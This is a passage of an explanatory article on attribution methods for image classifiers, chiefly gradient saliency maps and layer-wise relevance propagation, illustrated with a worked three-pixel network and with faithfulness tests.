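# Saliency maps, layer-wise relevance propagation and KernelSHAP as baselines for explaining image classifiers

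## What attribution maps and faithfulness tests are

Saliency maps, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and KernelSHAP are methods for explaining the output of an image classifier. Each takes a trained classifier, one image and one class, and scores how much each pixel or region of the image mattered to the output for that class. The methods date from 2013, 2015 and 2017 respectively, and researchers who propose a newer method, or a new way of testing methods, still often run one or more of them for comparison. The value of such a comparison depends on what the scores mean and what makes one set of scores better than another.

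### From pixels to a class score

A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), or about 150,000 in total. The classifier performs a long chain of arithmetic on those numbers, using weights that its developers set by training it on labelled images. It outputs one number for each class, called the class score or logit, which can be any size and either positive or negative. The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer.

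A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

P(c) = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Suppose the scores for zebra, horse and dog are 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a change to the image lowers only the horse score, to −1, the probability of zebra rises to 0.84 even though the zebra score is unchanged.

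Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the class score because a procedure can raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of the other classes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, also take the logit as the quantity to explain. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, allow either the probability or the logit, so the same method can explain different quantities in different papers.

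### Why nobody can look up the correct map

An attribution map is an array that scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to one output of a classifier. It is usually shown as a heatmap. Each map is specific to one image and one class, so the maps for "zebra" and "horse" on the same photograph can differ.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) note in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that no ground-truth attributions exist. A training label such as "zebra" gives the image's class but not how much each pixel should contribute. The network's weights are open to inspection and determine the class score for every possible image, but they don't by themselves determine how much a pixel mattered. That also depends on what the image is compared with, which someone has to choose.

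Two correct ways of measuring a pixel's importance can disagree even for a very simple model. Suppose the score is 2a + b, where pixel a has the value 1 and pixel b has the value 5. Raising a by one unit adds 2 to the score, while raising b by one unit adds only 1, so a looks more important. But setting a to zero lowers the score by 2 and setting b to zero lowers it by 5, which makes b look more important. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general version of this for linear models. The gradient multiplied by the pixel value is among the methods with the best possible result if a test removes pixels by setting them to zero, and the plain gradient is among them if the test adds uniform noise to the pixels instead.

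Deep networks leave more of these choices open. Sarpong and Commey sort them into five kinds, including what it means for a feature to be absent, what the image is compared with, and what quantity a method passes back through the network. They argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and that asking which of two maps is correct is usually ill-posed. The maps do differ in practice. In a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, which they cite, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

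Some maps are wrong on any definition, though. If a network is wired so that a region cannot affect the class score, a map that gives that region a high attribution score is wrong. Rao and colleagues built such networks to catch these errors.

### Faithfulness, localization and plausibility

Without a known correct map to compare against, researchers test maps for properties they want a good map to have. The central property is faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the model's output depends on, regardless of what a person would expect to see. Writing about language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be impossible to meet.

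Localization is the extent to which a map's high scores fall on the labelled object. It is easy to measure because many datasets include boxes or outlines drawn around the objects. Plausibility is how well a map agrees with what a person finds convincing, and researchers often measure it with the same boxes and outlines. Neither is the same as faithfulness. Rao and colleagues point out that scoring a map against a box assumes the model uses only what is inside the box, but networks also use context.

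A classifier can score well by relying on a watermark rather than on the animal in the image. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) used photographs of horses and zebras, added a text watermark to a random corner of some of the zebra training images, and trained a separate network for each proportion of marked zebras. The network trained with the highest proportion learned only the watermark. It classified every image in the watermarked test set correctly, but it labelled every animal in the clean test set a horse and scored 50%.

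Suppose one map of a marked zebra photograph has its high scores on the animal and another has them on the watermark in the corner. The second map is the faithful one, because this network would still answer "zebra" if someone painted over the animal, but would switch to "horse" if someone painted over the watermark. The first map is unfaithful even though it looks sensible and scores higher on localization.

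Most networks in the series were less clear-cut. When 15% of the zebra images had the watermark, Hinns and Martens's LRP maps already ranked it high, but they also ranked the animals' eyes high, and accuracy barely differed between the two test sets. A faithful map of such a network has to show both the watermark and the eyes.

Accidental watermarks do the same thing in real datasets. Lapuschkin and colleagues, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), found that a classifier relied on a copyright mark to predict "horse". *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how VGG16, a widely used network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, uses Chinese-character watermarks to predict the class "carton". *Mark My Words* (2023) reports that all the ImageNet networks in its study were sensitive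 to these watermarks, and that this sensitivity affected many other classes.

Training can also improve the look of the maps without changing the model much. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained classifiers on images with planted shortcuts and added a penalty that pushed the maps towards the outline of the object. The share of importance on the object rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy once the shortcuts stopped working rose by at most 1.6 points. Altering the training images, for instance by showing the model only the object, raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

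A faithfulness test checks an attribution map by experimenting on the classifier, because there is no known correct explanation to compare the map against. The tester changes the parts of the image that have high scores in the map, runs the classifier again and records how the output changes. Pixel flipping, for example, replaces pixels in order of their attribution scores and tracks how the class score changes.

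Even here the tester has to make a choice that can reverse the result. Suppose a classifier gives "zebra" 1 point if at least one of two identical watermarks is visible, plus half a point for stripes. A photograph with both watermarks and stripes scores 1.5. Map A highlights only one of the watermarks, and map B highlights only the stripes.

| Test | Score with map A | Score with map B | Better map |
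| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep only the highlighted part | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Delete the highlighted part | 1.5 | 1 | B |

The first test is called sufficiency and the second comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They also prove that each can disagree in this way with a third measure, infidelity, which checks whether the scores predict how much the output changes. They conclude that anyone who picks a test has to justify it by the explanation's purpose. That seems right, so "more faithful" in a results table means "better on this test".

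### Baseline methods, reference inputs and control maps

The word "baseline" has at least three meanings in this literature, and papers do not always say which they intend.

Saliency maps, LRP and KernelSHAP are baselines in the sense that they are established methods against which researchers compare other methods.

A reference input is the set of values that stand for "absent" when a method or a test hides part of an image. Black, the average colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the image are common choices. Picard and colleagues call this the baseline, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) uses "baseline input". *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) uses "baseline attribution methods" for methods that need a reference input, but a reader could easily take that phrase to mean methods used for comparison.

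No reference input is neutral. For example, covering a zebra's black stripes with black hides nothing. Picard and colleagues filled entire images with the reference input and found that the network still predicted some class with confidence for most of the reference inputs they tried. They also ranked more than 15 attribution methods by a deletion test on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the ranking changed with the reference input.

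A control map is a map made without using the model, such as random scores, a blob in the centre of the image, or the output of an edge filter. It sets a minimum that an attribution method should beat. If a method does no better than an edge filter, its good results may reflect the image more than the network.

Some evidence supports that worry. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings: with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, with the watermark on half of each, and with no watermark. The first group of networks learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC (a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.92 on images with the same pattern and fell to 0.79 when the watermark no longer went with dogs. But for all five attribution methods in the study, including two LRP variants, a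 visible watermark received about twice the average importance however the network had been trained. Whether the watermark had been informative or merely common in training explained only 2 to 3% of the variation. The paper's "model-independent baselines", an edge filter and the raw image, behaved much like the attribution methods.

This result is a serious problem for reading a map as a record of what a network has learned. It is somewhat weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful, because a network's output can depend on a watermark that carries no information about the class. The performance of networks that had never seen the watermark fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images carried it. Clark and colleagues also dropped the signs of the scores, so evidence for a class and evidence against it counted equally. Hinns and Martens averaged signed scores over each region first, and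 in their maps the watermark's rank did rise with the network's exposure to it in training. This difference in processing may explain part of the disagreement, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

### Convolutional networks and Vision Transformers

Two families of classifier appear in nearly all of these comparisons. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image, each computing a weighted sum of the pixels under it. The next layer does the same to the results, so later layers respond to larger areas and more complex patterns. Between layers, the network applies simple non-linear functions and usually pooling, which shrinks the grid by, for example, keeping only the largest value in each small block. Simonyan and colleagues' network had five convolutional layers, followed by fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit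 in the previous layer, and it output 1,000 class scores. VGG16 and the ResNet models are later CNNs.

A Vision Transformer (ViT) first cuts the image into square patches. In the common ViT-B/16 model, each patch is 16 pixels on a side, so a 224 by 224 image yields 196 patches. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers, and in every layer a step called attention updates each list with a weighted mixture of all the others. Distant parts of the image can therefore interact from the first layer. The model computes the mixing weights anew for each image, whereas a CNN's filters are fixed after training. The output therefore depends on products of quantities that both vary with the input, which complicates any method that passes a score backwards layer by layer. Hiding part of the image is arguably easier than in a CNN, because a patch can be left out instead of painted over.

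### The three-pixel network

Real classifiers are too large to work through on paper. The following network has three pixels, two hidden units and one class score, and is small enough to run each method on by hand:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − 2·x2 + x3)

f = h1 − h2

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the most common non-linear step between layers. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Pixel x1 feeds both h1, a unit that counts in favour of the class, and h2, a unit that counts against it.

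The input is (x1, x2, x3) = (3, 1, 0). Then:

h1 = ReLU(3 + 1) = 4

h2 = ReLU(3 − 2 + 0) = 1

f = 4 − 1 = 3

Both units are active here, but h2 only barely. If x2 were 2 instead of 1, the sum inside h2 would be 3 − 4 + 0 = −1, and the ReLU would output zero. The third pixel is connected to h2, but its value is 0, the same as in a black reference input.

The three methods assign credit for a class score of 3 in different ways. A gradient saliency map measures how fast the score changes when a pixel changes by a tiny amount. LRP passes the score back through the network, layer by layer, and gives each pixel the share that reaches it. KernelSHAP measures how much the score changes, on average, when a hidden region is revealed, over the different combinations of other regions that may be visible.

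## Gradient saliency maps

In results tables, "Saliency" or "vanilla gradient" usually refers to the gradient saliency map that Simonyan and colleagues proposed for CNNs in 2013. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 methods, including this one, on CNNs and Vision Transformers.

In an older sense of the term, from vision research, a "saliency map" predicts where people will look first in an image, and researchers check it against eye-tracking recordings. That kind of map needs no classifier, whereas a gradient saliency map is computed from one without human viewers and can have high values where nobody would look.

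Explaining a classifier by its gradient also predates the 2013 paper. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of the class probability, and kept the gradient's signs. In one experiment, they used a classifier that told handwritten twos from eights in 16-by-16-pixel images. It gave no probabilities, so they fitted a smooth approximation to its predictions and took the gradient of that. For some of the twos, the gradient highlighted blank areas where extra strokes would have turned the digit into an eight.

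Another experiment allowed a partial check of the gradients' signs, using a model that predicted whether chemical compounds cause mutations. Nine of ten substructures that chemists already knew to cause mutations had positive gradients, and all five known to counteract them had negative ones.

### From a class score to a map

Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear model, in which the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels. The size of a pixel's weight, they argue, defines its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

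S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

Each entry of w is the slope of the class score with respect to one input number. A large slope means that a small change to that number has a large effect on the score, and the paper expects such pixels to lie on the object. The procedure is:

1. Run the network on the image and choose a class score S_c, usually the highest.
2. Work backwards from S_c to find its slope with respect to every input number.
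3. Take the absolute value of each slope.
4. In a colour image, keep the largest of the three values at each pixel.

As a formula, with k running over red, green and blue:

M(i, j) = max_k |∂S_c / ∂I(i, j, k)|

Step 2 uses backpropagation, the procedure that also computes the weight updates during training. It applies the chain rule one layer at a time, starting from the score. In the three-pixel network, the score is f = h1 − h2, so its slope is +1 with respect to h1 and −1 with respect to h2. Both units are active for the input (3, 1, 0), and an active ReLU passes the slope on unchanged. An inactive one would pass on zero. Each pixel then adds up the slopes of the units it feeds, multiplied by the connecting weights:

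∂f/∂x1 = (1)(1) + (−1)(1) = 0

∂f/∂x2 = (1)(1) + (−1)(−2) = 3

∂f/∂x3 = (−1)(1) = −1

The gradient is (0, 3, −1), which makes the saliency map (0, 3, 1).

Computing a gradient saliency map takes one forward pass and one backward pass, however many pixels the image has. Hiding each pixel of a 224 by 224 image in turn would take over 50,000 forward passes. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that such methods can take hours for a single image.

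Implementations differ on step 4. The formula in Nishankar and colleagues takes the absolute value but not the maximum over the channels. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) summed the scores over the channels. They described the original method as using the two-norm (the square root of the sum of squares), although the original paper gives the maximum. The choice can change the ranking of pixels. Suppose one pixel has slopes of 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 in its three channels and another has 0.9, 0 and 0. The second pixel ranks higher by maximum absolute value (0.9 to 0.5), but the first ranks higher by the sum of absolute values (1.5 to 0.9).

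Simonyan and colleagues produced each map printed in their 2013 paper by averaging ten maps, computed on cropped and reflected versions of the image. The printed maps are therefore probably smoother than the output of a single backward pass.

### The localization experiment

Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps in the localization task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. The task was to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it, with five guesses allowed. They had trained the network only on class labels, without boxes.

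*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* used each saliency map to start a colour segmentation, then drew a bounding box from the result. The segmentation was needed because a map might highlight only the most distinctive part of an object. Pixels above the 95% quantile of the map supplied examples of the object's colours, and pixels below the 30% quantile supplied examples of the background's. GraphCut, a standard algorithm, then divided the image into object and background by colour. The box enclosed the largest connected piece of object, and the procedure ran once for each of the five most likely classes.

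The error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry. The group's entry from the year before, which was trained on labelled boxes, had an error rate of 50.0% on the same dataset.

Beating a fully supervised system was impressive for a method that needed one backward pass. But the error rate measures the maps rather indirectly. It depends a good deal on the colour segmentation, and for 17.7% of validation images the network's top five predictions did not include the right class, so no map could have helped. The experiment also tests localization rather than faithfulness.

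### Why an absent pixel can score high

The three-pixel network's saliency map is (0, 3, 1), so x3 ranks above x1, even though x3 is black and x1 is the brightest pixel in the image.

The ranking correctly orders the inputs by sensitivity. Raising x3 from 0 to 0.1 lowers the score from 3 to 2.9, while raising x1 from 3 to 3.1 changes nothing. But the ranking is wrong about how much each input contributed to the score of 3, because x3 is zero and adds nothing to either hidden unit, whereas setting x1 to zero would lower the score to 1.

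*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) shows the same effect in a photograph of a scooter, where the empty street has high sensitivity. Painting motorbike-like shapes onto the street would raise the scooter score, even though the street itself is not evidence of a scooter. The blank areas in Baehrens and colleagues' images of the digit 2 scored high for a similar reason.

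Ancona and colleagues call the two kinds of explanation local and global. A local attribution describes what tiny changes to the actual image would do, and a global one describes a feature's effect compared with a reference input. The empty street should score high for someone who wants to know which edits would change the classifier's answer, but not for someone who wants to know what in the photograph led the network to answer "scooter". Much of the criticism of saliency maps comes from people who ask the second question, and it is fair only if the map's user was asking that question too.

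The absolute value in step 3 also discards the gradient's sign. Brightening x3 would lower the class score, but its saliency would still be 1 if brightening it raised the score by the same amount. Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison for this reason. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that the absolute value gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. They suggested that this is because the sign depends on the lighting and surroundings as well as on the object. For example, a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient, while a bright ball on a dark background has a positive one.

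### Gradient×input

A simple way to stop absent pixels from scoring is to multiply each slope by the pixel's value:

R_i = x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i

Shrikumar and colleagues describe this as a first-order estimate of how much the score would change if the input were set to zero. In ReLU networks it also coincides with the simplest form of LRP. On the three-pixel network it gives:

| Quantity | x1 | x2 | x3 |
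| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Saliency | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient×input | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Fall in score when the pixel alone is set to zero | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Gradient×input corrects the score of x3, and its scores add up to the class score of 3. But it still gives x1 a score of zero, although removing x1 would lower the class score by 2.

Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value also introduces a reference input, the image whose pixels are all zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as 0, gradient×input can never highlight the ball, even if the classifier relies on it. They add that the maps look sharper after multiplication partly because a black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none.

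What a pixel value of zero means depends on how the images are encoded. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training image from their network's inputs, so zero meant that a pixel matched the average image, not that it was black. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) tests how such a change of encoding affects saliency maps. It compares two networks for handwritten digits that compute the same function, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their plain gradient maps are identical, but their gradient×input maps differ.

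The three-pixel network shows the same effect if we subtract 3 from every input pixel, so that 0 stands for bright and −3 for black, and adjust the network to compensate. The input becomes (0, −2, −3), while the network's score stays at 3 and the gradient at (0, 3, −1). Gradient×input changes from (0, 3, 0) to (0, −6, 3). The absent pixel now has a positive score, and x2, which previously had the only nonzero score, has a negative one.

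### Saturation

The zero for x1 is an example of saturation, in which a pixel matters a great deal but the score has stopped responding to it. Keep x2 at 1 and x3 at 0, and vary x1:

| x1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The score rises until x1 reaches 2 and then stays flat. At the actual value of 3, the slope is zero, so both the saliency map and gradient×input assign x1 an attribution of zero.

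Redundant evidence has the same effect. Suppose a network adds up the visibility of two identical watermarks, each between 0 and 1, and caps the total at 1. When both watermarks are fully visible, the total before capping is 2, so fading either one slightly does not change the output. Both get a saliency of zero, although the output depends entirely on them.

Gradients can also miss evidence against a class where the model's function is flat. In an example by Shrikumar and colleagues, two inputs of −1 switch off a ReLU that would be active if both were 0, lowering the output from 0.5 to 0.1. An inactive ReLU has a slope of zero, so the gradient is zero for both inputs even though they caused the drop.

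Baehrens and colleagues had already discussed the problem in 2009. They considered a point in the middle of a cluster, where the class probability peaks and the gradient is therefore zero. They proposed using second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slope changes and so show the direction in which the probability falls fastest. They acknowledged that this fails if the function is flat throughout the neighbourhood. It is not much help for the class score of a ReLU network either, because the score is piecewise linear and its second derivatives are zero inside each piece.

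### Noise and SmoothGrad

Saliency maps of photographs tend to look grainy, with high-scoring pixels scattered over the object and the background. Smilkov and colleagues accept that these scattered pixels could be central to the network's decision, but they conjecture that the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image, so its value at any single image means little.

Even the three-pixel network behaves a bit like this. Raising x2 from 1.4 to 1.6 switches h2 off. The score rises only from 4.2 to 4.6, but the gradient changes from (0, 3, −1) to (1, 1, 0), and x1 and x3 swap places in the ranking. A large CNN has far more ReLUs, and a small change to the image can switch some of them on or off.

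Smilkov and colleagues looked for such jumps in Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet. They moved in small steps from a photograph to a slightly noisy copy that looked the same to a person, and recorded the slopes for one pixel's red, green and blue values. The slopes changed considerably along the way, although the network classified every image correctly.

SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

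M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ_k M_c(x + ε_k), with each ε_k drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here M_c is the gradient of the class score and σ sets the strength of the noise. Noise of 10 to 20% of the image's range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Using 50 copies requires 50 forward and 50 backward passes. Adding noise to the images during training also made the maps sharper, and the two techniques worked best together.

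Averaging gradients over noisy copies helps only a little with saturation. With 20% noise on the three-pixel network, h2 is off in about a quarter of the copies, and the average gradient is roughly (0.25, 2.5, −0.75). The score for x1 is above zero because some copies fall where the curve is still rising. It is still smaller in magnitude than the score for the absent x3 because, like a single gradient, the average measures sensitivity.

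The evidence that SmoothGrad improves the maps was visual. The researchers inspected a random sample of 200 images and found its maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients. This is evidence that the maps look plausible, but smoothing would make a map look tidier even if the scattered pixels did matter to the network. The researchers also acknowledge that the sharpening might have another cause, such as noise affecting different textures differently.

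### Class score or probability

Baehrens and colleagues differentiated the class probability, whereas Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the class score. In the part of their 2013 paper about generating an image that maximizes a class, Simonyan and colleagues argued for the score because a procedure can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of rival classes. They also tried maximizing the probability, but the images were less striking. They used the score for the saliency maps as well.

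Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how the two gradients are related. Rearranged slightly, their result is:

∂P_c/∂x = P_c · (∂S_c/∂x − Σ_i P_i · ∂S_i/∂x)

The bracket is the slope of the chosen class's score minus the probability-weighted average slope of all the class scores. If a pixel raises every score equally, its slope for the probability is therefore zero, however large its slope for each score. A pixel can also affect the chosen class's probability without affecting its score. In the earlier example with zebra, horse and dog, a pixel that only lowers the horse score, by 1 per unit, has a slope of 0 for the zebra score but about 0.16 for the zebra probability.

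Probabilities also saturate, so the whole gradient shrinks towards zero as P_c approaches 1. This does little harm to a single map, because the gradient at every pixel shrinks by the same factor and software usually rescales a map before displaying it. But in an average over several crops or noisy copies, the ones on which the network is most confident contribute very little.

The class score has a more fundamental difficulty. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that anyone can add the same function g(x) to every class score without changing any probability:

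exp(S_c + g) / Σ_k exp(S_k + g) = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Adding the same differentiable function g(x) to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(g) cancels. But the gradient of the class score becomes ∇S_c + ∇g, so a suitable choice of g can produce any saliency map for a given image without changing the classifier's predictions.

The three-pixel network illustrates this if it has a second class whose score is always 0. For the input (3, 1, 0), the class scores are 3 and 0, and the probability of the first class is 0.95. Adding g = 5·x1 − 3·x2 to both scores changes them to 15 and 12 but leaves the probability at 0.95. The original and modified networks give the same probabilities for every other input too. Yet the saliency map for the first class changes from (0, 3, 1) to (5, 0, 1), so the second pixel goes from the highest saliency to zero.

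*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the trick on VGG19, a large CNN trained on ImageNet. The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original, and heatmaps based on those probabilities do not change. Heatmaps based on its class scores, however, highlight the upper left corner whatever the image shows. These heatmaps are computed from the last convolutional layer rather than the pixels, but the same cancellation applies.

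Nobody adds such a function to an ordinary network on purpose, so this example shows only that a map can mislead. But training does little to rule such a function out, because the usual loss depends on the scores only through the probabilities, which don't change when the same amount is added to every score. Lerma and Lucas conclude that two training runs could produce networks with matching probabilities and very different score gradients. They generally favour using probabilities rather than scores, except for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients.

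Another fix is to subtract the average of all the class scores from each score before taking the gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues do the equivalent by adjusting the weights of the last layer. Any function added to every class score then cancels, so the two versions of the three-pixel network get the same map again. The map now explains how far the class's score is above the average score. On ImageNet, that average covers 1,000 classes, most of them irrelevant to the photograph.

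If the gradient of the class score can be anything, it is odd that saliency maps of ordinary networks resemble the objects at least somewhat. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret propose treating exp(S_c) as an unnormalized estimate of how likely an image is among images of class c. Under this interpretation, the gradient gives the direction in which the image would become more typical of its class. It would resemble the object to the extent that the network has learned, as a by-product of training, what images of the class look like.

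They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by adding a training term that pulled the implied estimate towards the real distribution of images. The gradients became more structured and worked better as explanations, while pushing the estimate away from the data had the opposite effect. The extra term also cut the network's accuracy from 78% to 72%. If their account is right, a clear outline of a zebra in a saliency map may reflect what the network has learned about zebra photographs in general, and different features may have led it to choose "zebra" over "horse".

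## Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP divides the class score itself among the pixels, unlike a gradient saliency map. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) wanted to give each pixel a signed share of the score, which they call its relevance. Relevance is positive for evidence in favour of the class and negative for evidence against it.

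Bach et al. (2015) take a score of zero as the neutral point, at which the classifier is undecided about whether the object is present. They argue that the gradient cannot explain how far an image is from that point, because the gradient at the image has no direct relationship to the size of the score.

### The backward pass

LRP needs one forward pass and one backward pass:

1. Run the network on the image and record the output of every neuron, known as its activation.
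2. Give the output neuron of the chosen class a relevance equal to the class score, and give the other output neurons zero.
3. Split the relevance of each neuron among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed.
4. Add up the portions that each of those neurons receives.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, one layer at a time, until the relevance reaches the pixels.

Neuron i contributes z_ij = a_i · w_ij to neuron j, which is its activation multiplied by the connecting weight. Neuron j adds up these contributions and a learned constant b_j, called the bias, to get its input sum z_j. It then applies the ReLU. A proportional split passes this portion from j to i:

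R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

The relevance of neuron i is the sum of the portions it receives, R_i = Σ_j R_i←j. This way of splitting is the 0-rule, which some papers call LRP-0 or LRP-z.

In the three-pixel network, the class score of 3 is made up of 4 from h1 and −1 from h2, so those are the relevances of the two hidden units. The input to h1 was 3 from x1 and 1 from x2. The input to h2 was 3 from x1, −2 from x2 and 0 from x3, which add up to 1. So x1 receives 3/1 of −1, and x2 receives −2/1 of −1:

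| | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portion from h1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Portion from h2 | −3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Relevance | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The portion that x2 receives from h2 is positive because x2 holds down a unit that counts against the class.

### Conservation, and where it leaks

Conservation is the property that relevance adds up to the class score at every layer. It holds whenever the portions that each neuron passes down add up to that neuron's own relevance:

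Σ_i R_i = Σ_i Σ_j R_i←j = Σ_j Σ_i R_i←j = Σ_j R_j

The first step uses the definition of R_i, the second changes the order of addition, and the third uses the condition. Repeating the argument for each layer, from the output down to the input, shows that the relevances of the pixels sum to the class score.

The 0-rule meets the condition exactly in a network without biases. With biases, Bach and colleagues show that the portions add up to something else:

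Σ_i R_i←j = R_j · (1 − b_j / z_j)

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 5, contributions of 3 and 1 from its inputs, and a bias of 1. The inputs receive relevances of 3 and 1, and the bias absorbs the remaining 1. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) mentions leaving the bias out of the rule as one fix, which gives the inputs 3.75 and 1.25. This restores conservation but attributes the bias's contribution to the inputs.

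There is a second leak. If a neuron's contributions nearly cancel, z_j is close to zero and the ratio z_ij / z_j can become enormous. The ε-rule adds a small constant to keep the denominator away from zero:

R_i←j = z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

Without a bias, a neuron now passes on only |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε) of its relevance. With ε = 1 between the pixels and the hidden units, h1 passes on four fifths and h2 only half, and the map becomes (0.9, 1.8, 0), which adds up to 2.7. Some of this loss is intentional. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) says that a second purpose of ε is to damp weak and noisy contributions. If ε is very large, the stabilizer absorbs almost all the relevance.

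### One name for several rules

Bach and colleagues define LRP by a set of constraints, and they state that different algorithms can satisfy these constraints and give different results. The five rules below are common in work on image classifiers. A superscript plus means that negative values are replaced with zero, and a superscript minus means that positive values are replaced with zero.

| Rule | Fraction of R_j that goes to neuron i |
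| --- | --- |
| 0 | z_ij / z_j |
| ε | z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) |
| γ | a_i(w_ij + γ·w_ij⁺) / Σ_k a_k(w_kj + γ·w_kj⁺) |
| αβ | α · z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / Σ_k z_kj⁻, with α − β = 1 |
| z+ | z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺ |

The αβ-rule distributes relevance separately over positive and negative contributions, so the two cannot cancel in a denominator. (Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign.) *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, an early CNN, while α = 1 and β = 0 were more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. The second setting is the z+ rule, which ignores negative contributions.

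The γ-rule equals the 0-rule when γ = 0 and, provided the activations are not negative, approaches the z+ rule as γ grows. According to *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, a larger γ gives more robust maps that are empirically closer to Shapley values, which KernelSHAP estimates.

In the three-pixel network, changing only the rule between the hidden units and the pixels changes the pixels' relevance, even with the 0-rule kept at the output. Under the γ-rule and the z+ rule, h1 still passes on 3 and 1, because all its contributions are positive, but the relevance from h2 is distributed differently. With γ = 1, the contribution of x1 to h2 doubles to 6 while that of x2 stays at −2, for a sum of 4. So x1 receives 6/4 of −1, which is −1.5, and x2 receives −2/4 of −1, which is 0.5. Under the z+ rule, x1 receives the whole −1.

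| Rule below the hidden units | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| ε = 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 | 2.7 |
| γ = 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| z+ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The αβ row needs an exception for h1 because h1 has no negative contributions to receive the β part. Without the exception, h1 would pass on twice its relevance.

The top pixel is x2 under the 0-rule, but x1 under the z+ rule and under the γ-rule with any γ above 1. LRP is therefore a family of methods, and a results table that lists only "LRP" omits the rule and settings, which can change which pixel ranks first.

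### Is conservation enough?

The main argument for conservation is that it gives the relevance scores a unit. If the shares add up to the class score, a researcher can sum the relevance in a region and say how much of the class score that region accounts for. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) used relevance this way to measure how much a classifier relies on context, dividing the average positive relevance outside an object's bounding box by the average inside it.

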